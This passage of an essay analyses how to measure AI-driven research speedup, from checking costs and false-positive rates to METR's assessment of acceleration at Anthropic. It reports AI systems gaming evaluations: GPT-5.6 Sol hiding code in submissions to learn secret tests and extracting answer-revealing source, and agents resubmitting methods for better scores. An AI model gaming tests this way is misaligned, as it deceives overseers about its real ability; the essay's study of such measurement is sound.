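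| Uplift in value | 41% | 24% | 22% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 281% | 50% |

The unneeded tools more than double the count and raise the uplift on new tasks from 50 to 281 per cent, because the 20 hours they would have taken by hand now count as time saved. The value of the day's work falls, because the tools add nothing to it and leave the engineer an hour less for everything else. The uplift on old tasks stays the same because the engineer never built such tools before AI.

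Once faults and repairs are included, the uplift on old tasks falls to 20 per cent, because each working pull request takes 40 minutes instead of 30. The uplift on new tasks stays at 50 per cent only if each repair counts as a separate task. It is 25 per cent if only the six finished changes count.

If nobody notices the two faults, the engineer uses the last hour for two new changes instead of repairs. The measured uplift would then be 33 per cent on old tasks and 50 per cent on new ones, the same as on the ordinary day. The uplift in value would still be 22 per cent at most, and lower if the faulty code damaged anything others had built on it.

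## Rate of validated findings

The rate of validated findings is the number of results that pass an independent check, divided by the researcher hours spent producing and checking them. This definition requires a check because an engineer's unnoticed mistakes don't affect most speedup measures. The hours should include outside checkers' time, because otherwise a group could raise its rate by sending out more drafts for checking.

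Let $D$ be the number of drafts a group produces in a month, $a$ the share of drafts that are right, $K$ the hours available for checking, $k$ the hours it takes to check one draft, and $H$ all the hours the group works. Checking capacity is $K/k$, the number of drafts the group has time to check. If the check passes every right draft and no wrong one, then

$$\text{rate} = \frac{a \times \min(D,\; K/k)}{H}$$

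where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose a group works 400 hours a month. Without AI, each draft takes 30 hours to write and 10 hours for another member to check, so the group finishes ten drafts a month, and six are right. AI then cuts the writing time to six hours. If the group still spends 300 hours writing and 100 checking, it produces fifty drafts and checks ten of them. Output volume rises fivefold, but the group still has six validated findings. It can do a little better by skimming all the drafts and checking the most promising ones. If seven of those ten are right, the speedup in validated findings is 1.17.

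AI can also lower the rate of validated findings. Its drafts are sometimes harder to follow, and if each took fifteen hours to check, 100 hours would cover fewer than seven drafts and yield four findings, a speedup of 0.67.

The group would gain much more by moving hours from writing to checking.

| | Without AI | With AI, same checking hours | With AI, hours moved to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
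| Hours spent writing | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Hours spent checking | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Drafts written | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Drafts checked | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Validated findings | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Findings per 100 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

The speedup in the last column is 2.5, even though the group writes half as many drafts as in the middle column. If writing took no time, the group could check forty drafts and the speedup would be 4. Checking time limits the speedup, as in the formula for reviewing and redoing AI drafts, and only faster checking or a larger share of correct drafts can raise that limit.

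Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the whole economy around this limit. They assume that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They conclude that people's capacity to verify will cap the value of what AI produces. Their conclusion holds only where people do the checking. Computers can check formal proofs, for example, so the cost of checking them could fall as quickly as the cost of writing them.

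### How many accepted results are true

Real checks make mistakes, so some of the results that pass are false. Suppose a group tests 100 ideas and 20 of them are right. Its experiments detect 80 per cent of the right ideas, and 5 per cent of the wrong ones pass by chance. Then 16 right ideas and 4 wrong ones pass, and 80 per cent of the accepted results are true. If $h$ is the share of tested ideas that are right, $w$ the chance of detecting a right one (the power of the test) and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, then

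$$\text{share of accepted results that are true} = \frac{hw}{hw + (1-h)\alpha}$$

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used this calculation to argue that in most fields a claimed finding is more likely to be false than true. The share of claimed findings that are true falls quickly when few of the tested ideas are right. In one example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. With 60 per cent power, six real links pass the significance test, along with about 5,000 false ones.

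AI could push other fields in this direction by making weak ideas easier to test. Suppose the group uses AI to test 400 more ideas, and only 1 per cent of them are right.

| | Original 100 ideas | 400 added ideas | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ideas | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Right ideas that pass | 16 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Wrong ideas that pass | 4 | 19.8 | 23.8 |
| Share of accepted results that are true | 80% | 14% | 45% |

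The group now has only 1.2 times as many true results as before, although its accepted results have risen from 20 to 43, a speedup of 2.2 by that count. It also has six times as many false results, so anyone who builds on one of its accepted results is more likely than not to be building on a mistake. This is due to the quality of the added ideas. If 20 per cent of them had been right, like the group's own, the share of true results would have stayed at 80 per cent and the number of true results would have risen fivefold.

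Experiments that are easy to run are also easy to repeat. Ioannidis gives a version of the formula for several teams that study the same question, and it also applies to one agent that runs a test many times and reports any success. If the agent runs ten independent tests of each of the original 100 ideas, nearly all 20 right ideas pass at least once, but so do 32 of the 80 wrong ones. The share of accepted results that are true falls from 80 to 38 per cent. Some of the agents in Anthropic's study of alignment failures did something similar when they resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score.

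Biased analysis has a similar effect. Ioannidis uses $u$ for the share of failed analyses that researchers nevertheless report as findings. If $u$ is 10 per cent in the original example, the accepted results include 16.4 right ideas and 11.6 wrong ones, so 59 per cent are true.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they call Ioannidis's argument partly circular because no study in his model can provide more than modest evidence. In the formula above, a pass multiplies the odds that an idea is right by $w/\alpha$, or 16 in the example, whether the result barely passed or passed by a wide margin. Researchers who consider the strength of each result can therefore do better than the formula suggests. The objection casts doubt on the claim that most findings are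 false, but testing weaker ideas would still lower the share that are true.

### How long to check a draft

The time a draft takes to check depends on how careful the checker is, and Lijo has a model of how careful it pays to be. An AI draft contains an error with probability $q$. If there is an error, the checker finds it within $v$ minutes with probability

$$s(v) = 1 - e^{-v/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error. An error that the checker finds takes $r$ minutes to repair. An escaped error costs someone $c$ minutes later on, and $c$ is larger than $r$. The expected time that depends on checking is therefore

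$$v + q\,[\,s(v)\,r + (1 - s(v))\,c\,]$$

After $v$ minutes, a share $qe^{-v/\kappa}$ of drafts still contain an error that the checker hasn't found. One more minute of checking finds about $1/\kappa$ of these errors, and each one found saves $c - r$ minutes. Another minute is therefore worthwhile as long as the share of drafts with an unfound error is above

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - r}$$

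The checker reaches that point after

$$v^{*} = \kappa \ln(q/q^{\dagger})$$

minutes, and should not check at all if $q$ is already below $q^{\dagger}$.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if it escapes, so $q^{\dagger}$ is 5/590, or 0.85 per cent.

| Drafts that contain an error | Minutes of checking | Drafts with an escaped error |
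|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth always saves the same 11.5 minutes, as long as the drafts still need checking. A checker with better drafts stops sooner, at the same level of remaining risk, so a more accurate AI makes the work faster but doesn't change the rate of escaped errors until it is good enough to use unchecked. To reduce escaped errors, the group has to make errors easier to find, for example by requiring a source for every figure. If errors took half as long to find, about half as many would escape.

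All of this assumes that the checker knows the error rate. Suppose that 30 per cent of drafts contain an error but the checker believes that 3 per cent do. The next table applies Lijo's numbers to a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand, assuming that getting an AI draft takes four minutes and that briefs written by hand have no errors.

| | Checker who knows the error rate | Checker who trusts the AI too much |
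|---|---|---|
| Minutes of checking | 17.8 | 6.3 |
| Total minutes on the clock | 24.7 | 12.5 |
| Briefs with an escaped error | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Total minutes, including the cost of escaped errors | 29.8 | 63.3 |
| Speedup on the clock | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Speedup including the cost of escaped errors | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The overconfident checker saves about 12 minutes of checking, but the overall result is a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the time lost to errors is counted. In general, a checker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of $m$ and still does some checking loses $\kappa(m - 1 - \ln m)$ minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so too much caution is the smaller mistake.

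The exact results rest on five assumptions:

- A draft has at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve above.
- Repairs introduce no new errors.
- The checker decides how long to check by minimising total time, including the cost of escaped errors to other people.
- The checker settles on a checking time in advance and doesn't stop at the first error.

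The fourth assumption is the least realistic for research, since the person who lets an error through is often not the one who loses weeks to it. Someone who ignores the harm to others will check too little even if they know the error rate exactly. When Lijo tried other curves for finding errors, the logarithmic rule failed and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant, but trusting the AI too much never made the work slower or more reliable. If the checker stops at the first error, the rate of escaped errors rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60 per cent when 30 per cent of drafts are wrong to 0.84 per cent when 2 per cent are.

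Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts had an error.

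When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but 96 per cent of its reviews checked either nothing or everything, so the gradual increase in the theoretical model didn't appear. When Lijo told it that 3 per cent of drafts had an error and the true figure was 30 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Using the time values it had been given, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Warning it that the 3 per cent figure was unverified hardly helped. The experiment supports the prediction about over-trust for one AI model that had been told how much time checking and errors would take. It provides little evidence about how people check research, where nobody knows those times in advance and nine lookups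 don't cover everything that could be wrong.

### Agents that wrote two rejected papers

Some recent studies show how independent checking changes the apparent output of AI agents doing research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference.

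The agents reviewed the literature, fixed their own computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Measured by output volume, AI produced two papers in under a week. The original authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting, but neither agent had made much progress on its question.

The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. In the terms of Ioannidis's formula, these tests had low power. If a test detects only 20 per cent of correct ideas, a negative result is weak evidence that an idea is wrong, and an agent that drops every idea that fails the test will discard four out of five correct ones. More attempts at the same speed would not help much.

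The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review rounds. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and got similar results. The study shows that some agents could do all the engineering for a paper without producing a validated finding. It doesn't show how much they would speed up a researcher who stopped them from abandoning good ideas.

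### 722 mathematics manuscripts

AI has produced far more results for people to check in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems or groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

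Some of the results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. About 42 per cent of the main results have such proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If that share applies to the 372 groups, about 156 have a machine-checked proof. The count of OpenAI's output is therefore 722, 372 or about 156, depending on what counts as a result and whether it must be machine-checked. None of these counts measures speedup, because nobody knows how many of the problems mathematicians would have solved without AI in the same time.

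Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. If the audit found it, the episode gives little evidence about what independent checkers would find.

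Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4 per cent, but this is only a lower limit on the share with serious errors because mathematicians had barely begun to read them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about those without a Lean proof. If 58 per cent of the manuscripts lack one and each takes an expert twenty hours to check, checking them would take about 8,400 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

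A smaller test in February gives some idea of how reliable OpenAI's own judgement is. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shared attempts at all ten problems in a challenge set by leading experts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, at least five attempts were likely to be correct, while one that OpenAI had been confident in was wrong.

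Machine checking removes most of the doubt about whether a proof works, but people still need to check what it proves. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the problem is unlikely to be fatal, because Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution.

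Lean also can't check whether a result is new. After OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list maintained by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Bloom replied that the model had found existing solutions he hadn't known about, The Decoder reported. The solutions were useful to him, but they were other people's validated findings.

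### Three time horizons for one model

An automatic check is fast enough to keep up with AI, but the AI may learn to fool it. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the answer.

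| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR doesn't consider any of the three a reliable measure of what the model can do. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly.

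A laboratory that counts experiments passing automatic tests faces the same choice. If it doesn't look for cheating, it is using the measure in the bottom row. METR could distinguish the rows only by examining how the model had passed, which takes extra time.

### When stricter checks don't help

*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether stricter checks lead to better results, with the hypothesis and analysis fixed in advance. The experiment used two practical problems, scheduling factory jobs and deciding how much computing work vehicles should pass to roadside equipment. In each of 100 trials per problem, a small language model proposed twenty rules and a random generator proposed another twenty. Three automatic checks of increasing strictness then screened the same proposals. From each group, the researchers took the best rule that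 passed and scored it once on new data.

The model's advantage over random proposals was expected to grow with stricter checks. In scheduling, it was 0.28 points under the weakest and middle checks and 0.38 under the strictest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the vehicle problem, the advantage fell from 0.10 to 0.06 under the strictest check, a statistically significant drop.

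The strictest check sometimes rejected good rules. In one trial, five of the model's rules passed the middle check, and the best of them scored 0.52 on new data. The strictest check rejected two of the five, including the best, and the rule chosen instead scored zero. In the earlier formula, a stricter check can therefore lower the power $w$ along with the false-positive rate $\alpha$.

A check can only select from the ideas that were proposed. The best random rule beat the model's best rule in about half of the trials, and combining both sets of proposals improved the scheduling results by 1.52 points. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the data, and combining the sets didn't help in the vehicle problem.

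The experiment has narrow implications for AI research. Its model had half a billion parameters, far fewer than the systems research labs use. The weakest and middle checks led to the same rule in 199 of 200 trials, so the experiment barely compared them. It also measured how good the chosen rule was, whereas the main purpose of checking research is usually to keep false results from spreading. It does show that spending more time on checking doesn't necessarily produce more findings, especially if a group's ideas are poor.

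### Measuring validated findings when checks are slow, rare or wrong

Validation can take so long that the AI tools have changed by the time the results are in. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved part of a famous problem in theoretical physics, the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Five physicists spent about a month assessing the 1,147-page proof before they released it. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post very critical of the claim, their assessment of the main result mostly checks that the Lean code agrees with the text.

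A group that can't check every manuscript can check a random sample. Suppose experts check fifty of the 722 manuscripts this way and find that 45 are right. The best estimate for the whole set is then 90 per cent, or about 650 manuscripts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 78 to 97 per cent. Buzzard chose his thirty manuscripts from his own field, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for the rest. Even a random sample doesn't show which of the unchecked manuscripts are right, so building on one of them is as risky as before, though the size of the risk is better known.

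A group can also use sampling to decide when to stop checking. If a run of drafts contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below three divided by the number of drafts checked. In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. Establishing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 352 consecutive error-free drafts of the same kind.

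Validated findings are also rare, so a speedup calculated from them is imprecise. If a group has six findings in the year before it adopts AI and nine in the year after, the speedup is 1.5. Assuming findings arrive at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5. Pooling many groups or counting smaller results, such as individual experiments that another person has reproduced, makes the estimate more precise. Comparing samples of drafts also takes a lot of checking. If 60 per cent of one kind of draft and 50 per cent of another are right, researchers need to check almost 400 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

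The checkers may be wrong. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues note, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A company can also submit many AI papers and report only those that reviewers accept. Using AI to check AI makes checking cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20 per cent if they always miss the same errors.

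Planting known errors shows how much a checker misses. Suppose reviewers catch 75 per cent of the planted errors and never reject right work. They pass 70 of 100 unassisted drafts and 125 of 200 assisted ones, which looks like a speedup of 1.79. If $s$ is the share of errors they catch, the number of drafts that are actually right is

$$\frac{\text{drafts passed} - (1 - s) \times \text{drafts checked}}{s}$$

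This gives 60 right drafts without AI and 100 with it, a speedup of 1.67. The correction depends on reviewers catching planted errors about as often as natural ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89 per cent of wrong figures copied from another company, but only 44 to 67 per cent of other kinds. If the reviewers in this example caught only 60 per cent of natural errors, the same counts would mean 50 right drafts without AI and 75 with it, a speedup of 1.5. Planting errors is also harder in fuzzy work, including much safety research, where experts may disagree about what counts as an error.

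Some mistakes appear only when other people try to use or repeat the work. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree with Ioannidis but show that repeating studies raises the share of accepted findings that are true. They cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 reported links studied at least three times held up consistently. In the earlier example with weak AI ideas, 43 results passed and 45 per cent of them were true. If the group repeats only those 43 experiments, with new data and the same error rates, about 15 true results and one false one pass again, so 93 per cent are true. The group loses about four true results and adds 43 experiments to the original 500.

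Retesting findings takes time, and people tend to retest the results they care about, so errors in obscure work can go unnoticed for years. A group's count of validated findings therefore has to be revised as some of them fail later tests. Older findings have had more time to fail, so comparing this year's assisted work with unassisted work from three years ago will favor AI unless both sets have had the same time for follow-up.

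## Speedup of a whole laboratory

An AI company doesn't have to count its findings one by one to see whether its research is getting faster. Most of that research goes into a few models, and the company can test how good those are. The usual measure is how quickly its models improve on a collection of benchmarks, compared with how quickly they improved in an earlier period. If an index of benchmark scores rises by $\Delta I_0$ points over $\Delta t_0$ years in the earlier period and by $\Delta I_1$ points over $\Delta t_1$ years in the later one, then

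$$\text{laboratory acceleration} = \frac{\Delta I_1/\Delta t_1}{\Delta I_0/\Delta t_0}$$

If an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the acceleration is 2. This is a fixed-time quality gain over one calendar year, expressed as a ratio. Because the baseline is the company's own past, anything else that changed between the two periods, such as hiring or a new training method, also affects the ratio.

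### What a point is worth

An index like this uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. The size of a point depends on how the statistical model spaces out the hard tasks. With a different spacing, the same year's gain might be 12 points instead of 20, and the acceleration would be 1.2.

Converting quality back into time avoids this problem for a single piece of work, because someone can keep working without AI until they match the assisted version. A company can't make that comparison, so nobody will see how long Anthropic would have taken to build its latest models without AI. A claim that it made two years of progress in one year therefore still depends on counting points.

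Whether AI progress appears to accelerate can depend on the index used. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capabilities. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration.

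Even the same scores can lead to different estimates of progress. In a discussion on the blog of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, one chart showed Claude Mythos Preview improving at the usual rate, while on Anthropic's index the model seemed to deliver about six months of progress in 2.2 months. According to one participant, both charts started from Anthropic's scores, but one had converted them to Epoch AI's scale.

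Revenue has a natural unit, unlike benchmark points, but an industry's revenue growth can accelerate without any company growing faster than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

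### From researcher uplift to laboratory acceleration

Researcher uplift holds compute fixed, while laboratory acceleration includes compute and every other input. Kwa links the two with a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

$$\text{research speedup} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is the researcher uplift and $C$ is the factor by which compute grows. If compute stays the same, Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.83 gives $2.83^{0.55}$, or about 1.77 times the progress. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.52, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90 per cent of the coding.

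Growth in compute can make AI's contribution look larger than it is. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which multiplies research input by about 1.6 even if AI tools don't help. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, research would go 5.1 times as fast, with AI accounting for a factor of 2 and compute for about 2.5.

Cotra adds another step. A model's capabilities depend both on how good the training methods are and on how much compute goes into training. AI may help researchers find better methods faster, but if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, only part of the progress accelerates. If $s$ is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and those methods now improve $m$ times as fast, then

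$$\text{laboratory acceleration} = sm + (1 - s)$$

If better methods used to account for half of the progress, they must improve 3 times as fast to double total progress. If they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in the search for better methods. The speed of that search is then the square root of researcher uplift, so the uplift must be between 4 and 9.

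The next table uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that better methods accounted for half of earlier progress.

| Researcher uplift | Speedup in finding better methods | Laboratory acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3.52 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Kwa and Cotra disagree about how much uplift a doubling takes mainly because Kwa means a doubling of the speed of research, while Cotra means a doubling of the speed at which models improve.

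Sustaining a doubled pace of research is harder than reaching it, because a company that goes twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast. Suppose hiring used to double a company's research labour every year, and this was just enough to keep progress steady as ideas became harder to find. If we ignore compute, sustaining twice that rate of progress requires labour to quadruple every year. Hiring only doubles it, so the uplift from AI has to double every year too. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic's researchers may need an uplift of around 10 by now, though she calls this very uncertain.

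### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, training compute, headcount, staff surveys by team, code counts, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about fifteen key staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that models the company never released could go on the same timeline as the public ones.

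METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. These figures are the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the project, but the team disagreed considerably.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration,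 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of models matters because the data could show either a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10. The pace looks twice as fast over the year that includes the jump and 1.5 times as fast over two years, then returns to normal the year after the jump. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Adding recent internal models makes the one-off jump explanation harder to defend, and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. The Indian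 Express describes three of these internal models, which finished training between July and October 2026, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Brinsa gives METR's subjective estimate of AI's share as roughly 80 per cent. At that share, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

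Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to The Indian Express, this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

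An uplift of 12 is compatible with a laboratory acceleration of about 2. The table above gives 2.5 for that uplift, before allowing for ideas that have become harder to find. But METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. Respondents voted with emoji, and nothing suggests that they compared the same tasks with and without AI. Someone who now runs ten experiments in an afternoon may feel ten times faster even if nine were not worth running.

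Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, the redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

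Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding technical details, but without them outsiders can't tell whether they would divide the credit as METR did. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

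### Progress on well-specified tasks

METR's estimate covers tasks with a clear result. The journalists Chan and Huamani, reporting the findings in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade, unlike "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Companies can train models directly on gradable tasks, so models may improve faster on them than on other tasks. If models improved at 1.9 times the old rate on gradable tasks and at the old rate on messy ones, an index that weighted both equally would rise at 1.45 times the old rate.

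The estimate could also be too low. METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. But Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

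### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Several other published yardsticks are often quoted alongside METR's estimate, but they don't all measure speed.

| Yardstick | What it measures | Definition of speedup |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Index points per year, compared with an earlier period | Fixed-time quality gain |
| Anthropic's doubling threshold | The pace of capabilities progress, compared with the fastest earlier pace | Fixed-time quality gain, if AI plausibly caused it |
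| Anthropic's research index | Share of its AI research that Claude leads | None, since a share of work is not a speed |
| OpenAI's research intern | Whether a system can do research tasks that take people a few days | None, since it sets a quality bar but compares no times |
| Polls of Anthropic staff | How much faster people think they work | Whichever one the respondent has in mind |

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

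Anthropic's public judgements have moved towards the threshold during 2026. Its February risk report concluded that the risk from automated research was low enough to accept. A review by METR (2026) in May found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, because its staff survey had too small a sample and badly framed questions, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, as Kwa reports.

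In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the threshold of 2 look further away than it was.

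The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic already has.

Both positions are defensible because the policy and METR's estimate use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest pace sustained before AI helped much. If the fastest pace had been 1.2 times the average, an acceleration of 1.9 would become 1.6. Counting only the 80 per cent of the increase that METR attributes to AI would lower it to about 1.4, though the policy as Cotra describes it requires only that AI be a plausible cause. However, AI was already helping researchers during part of METR's baseline period. If that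 help raised the baseline pace, 1.9 understates the true effect of AI.

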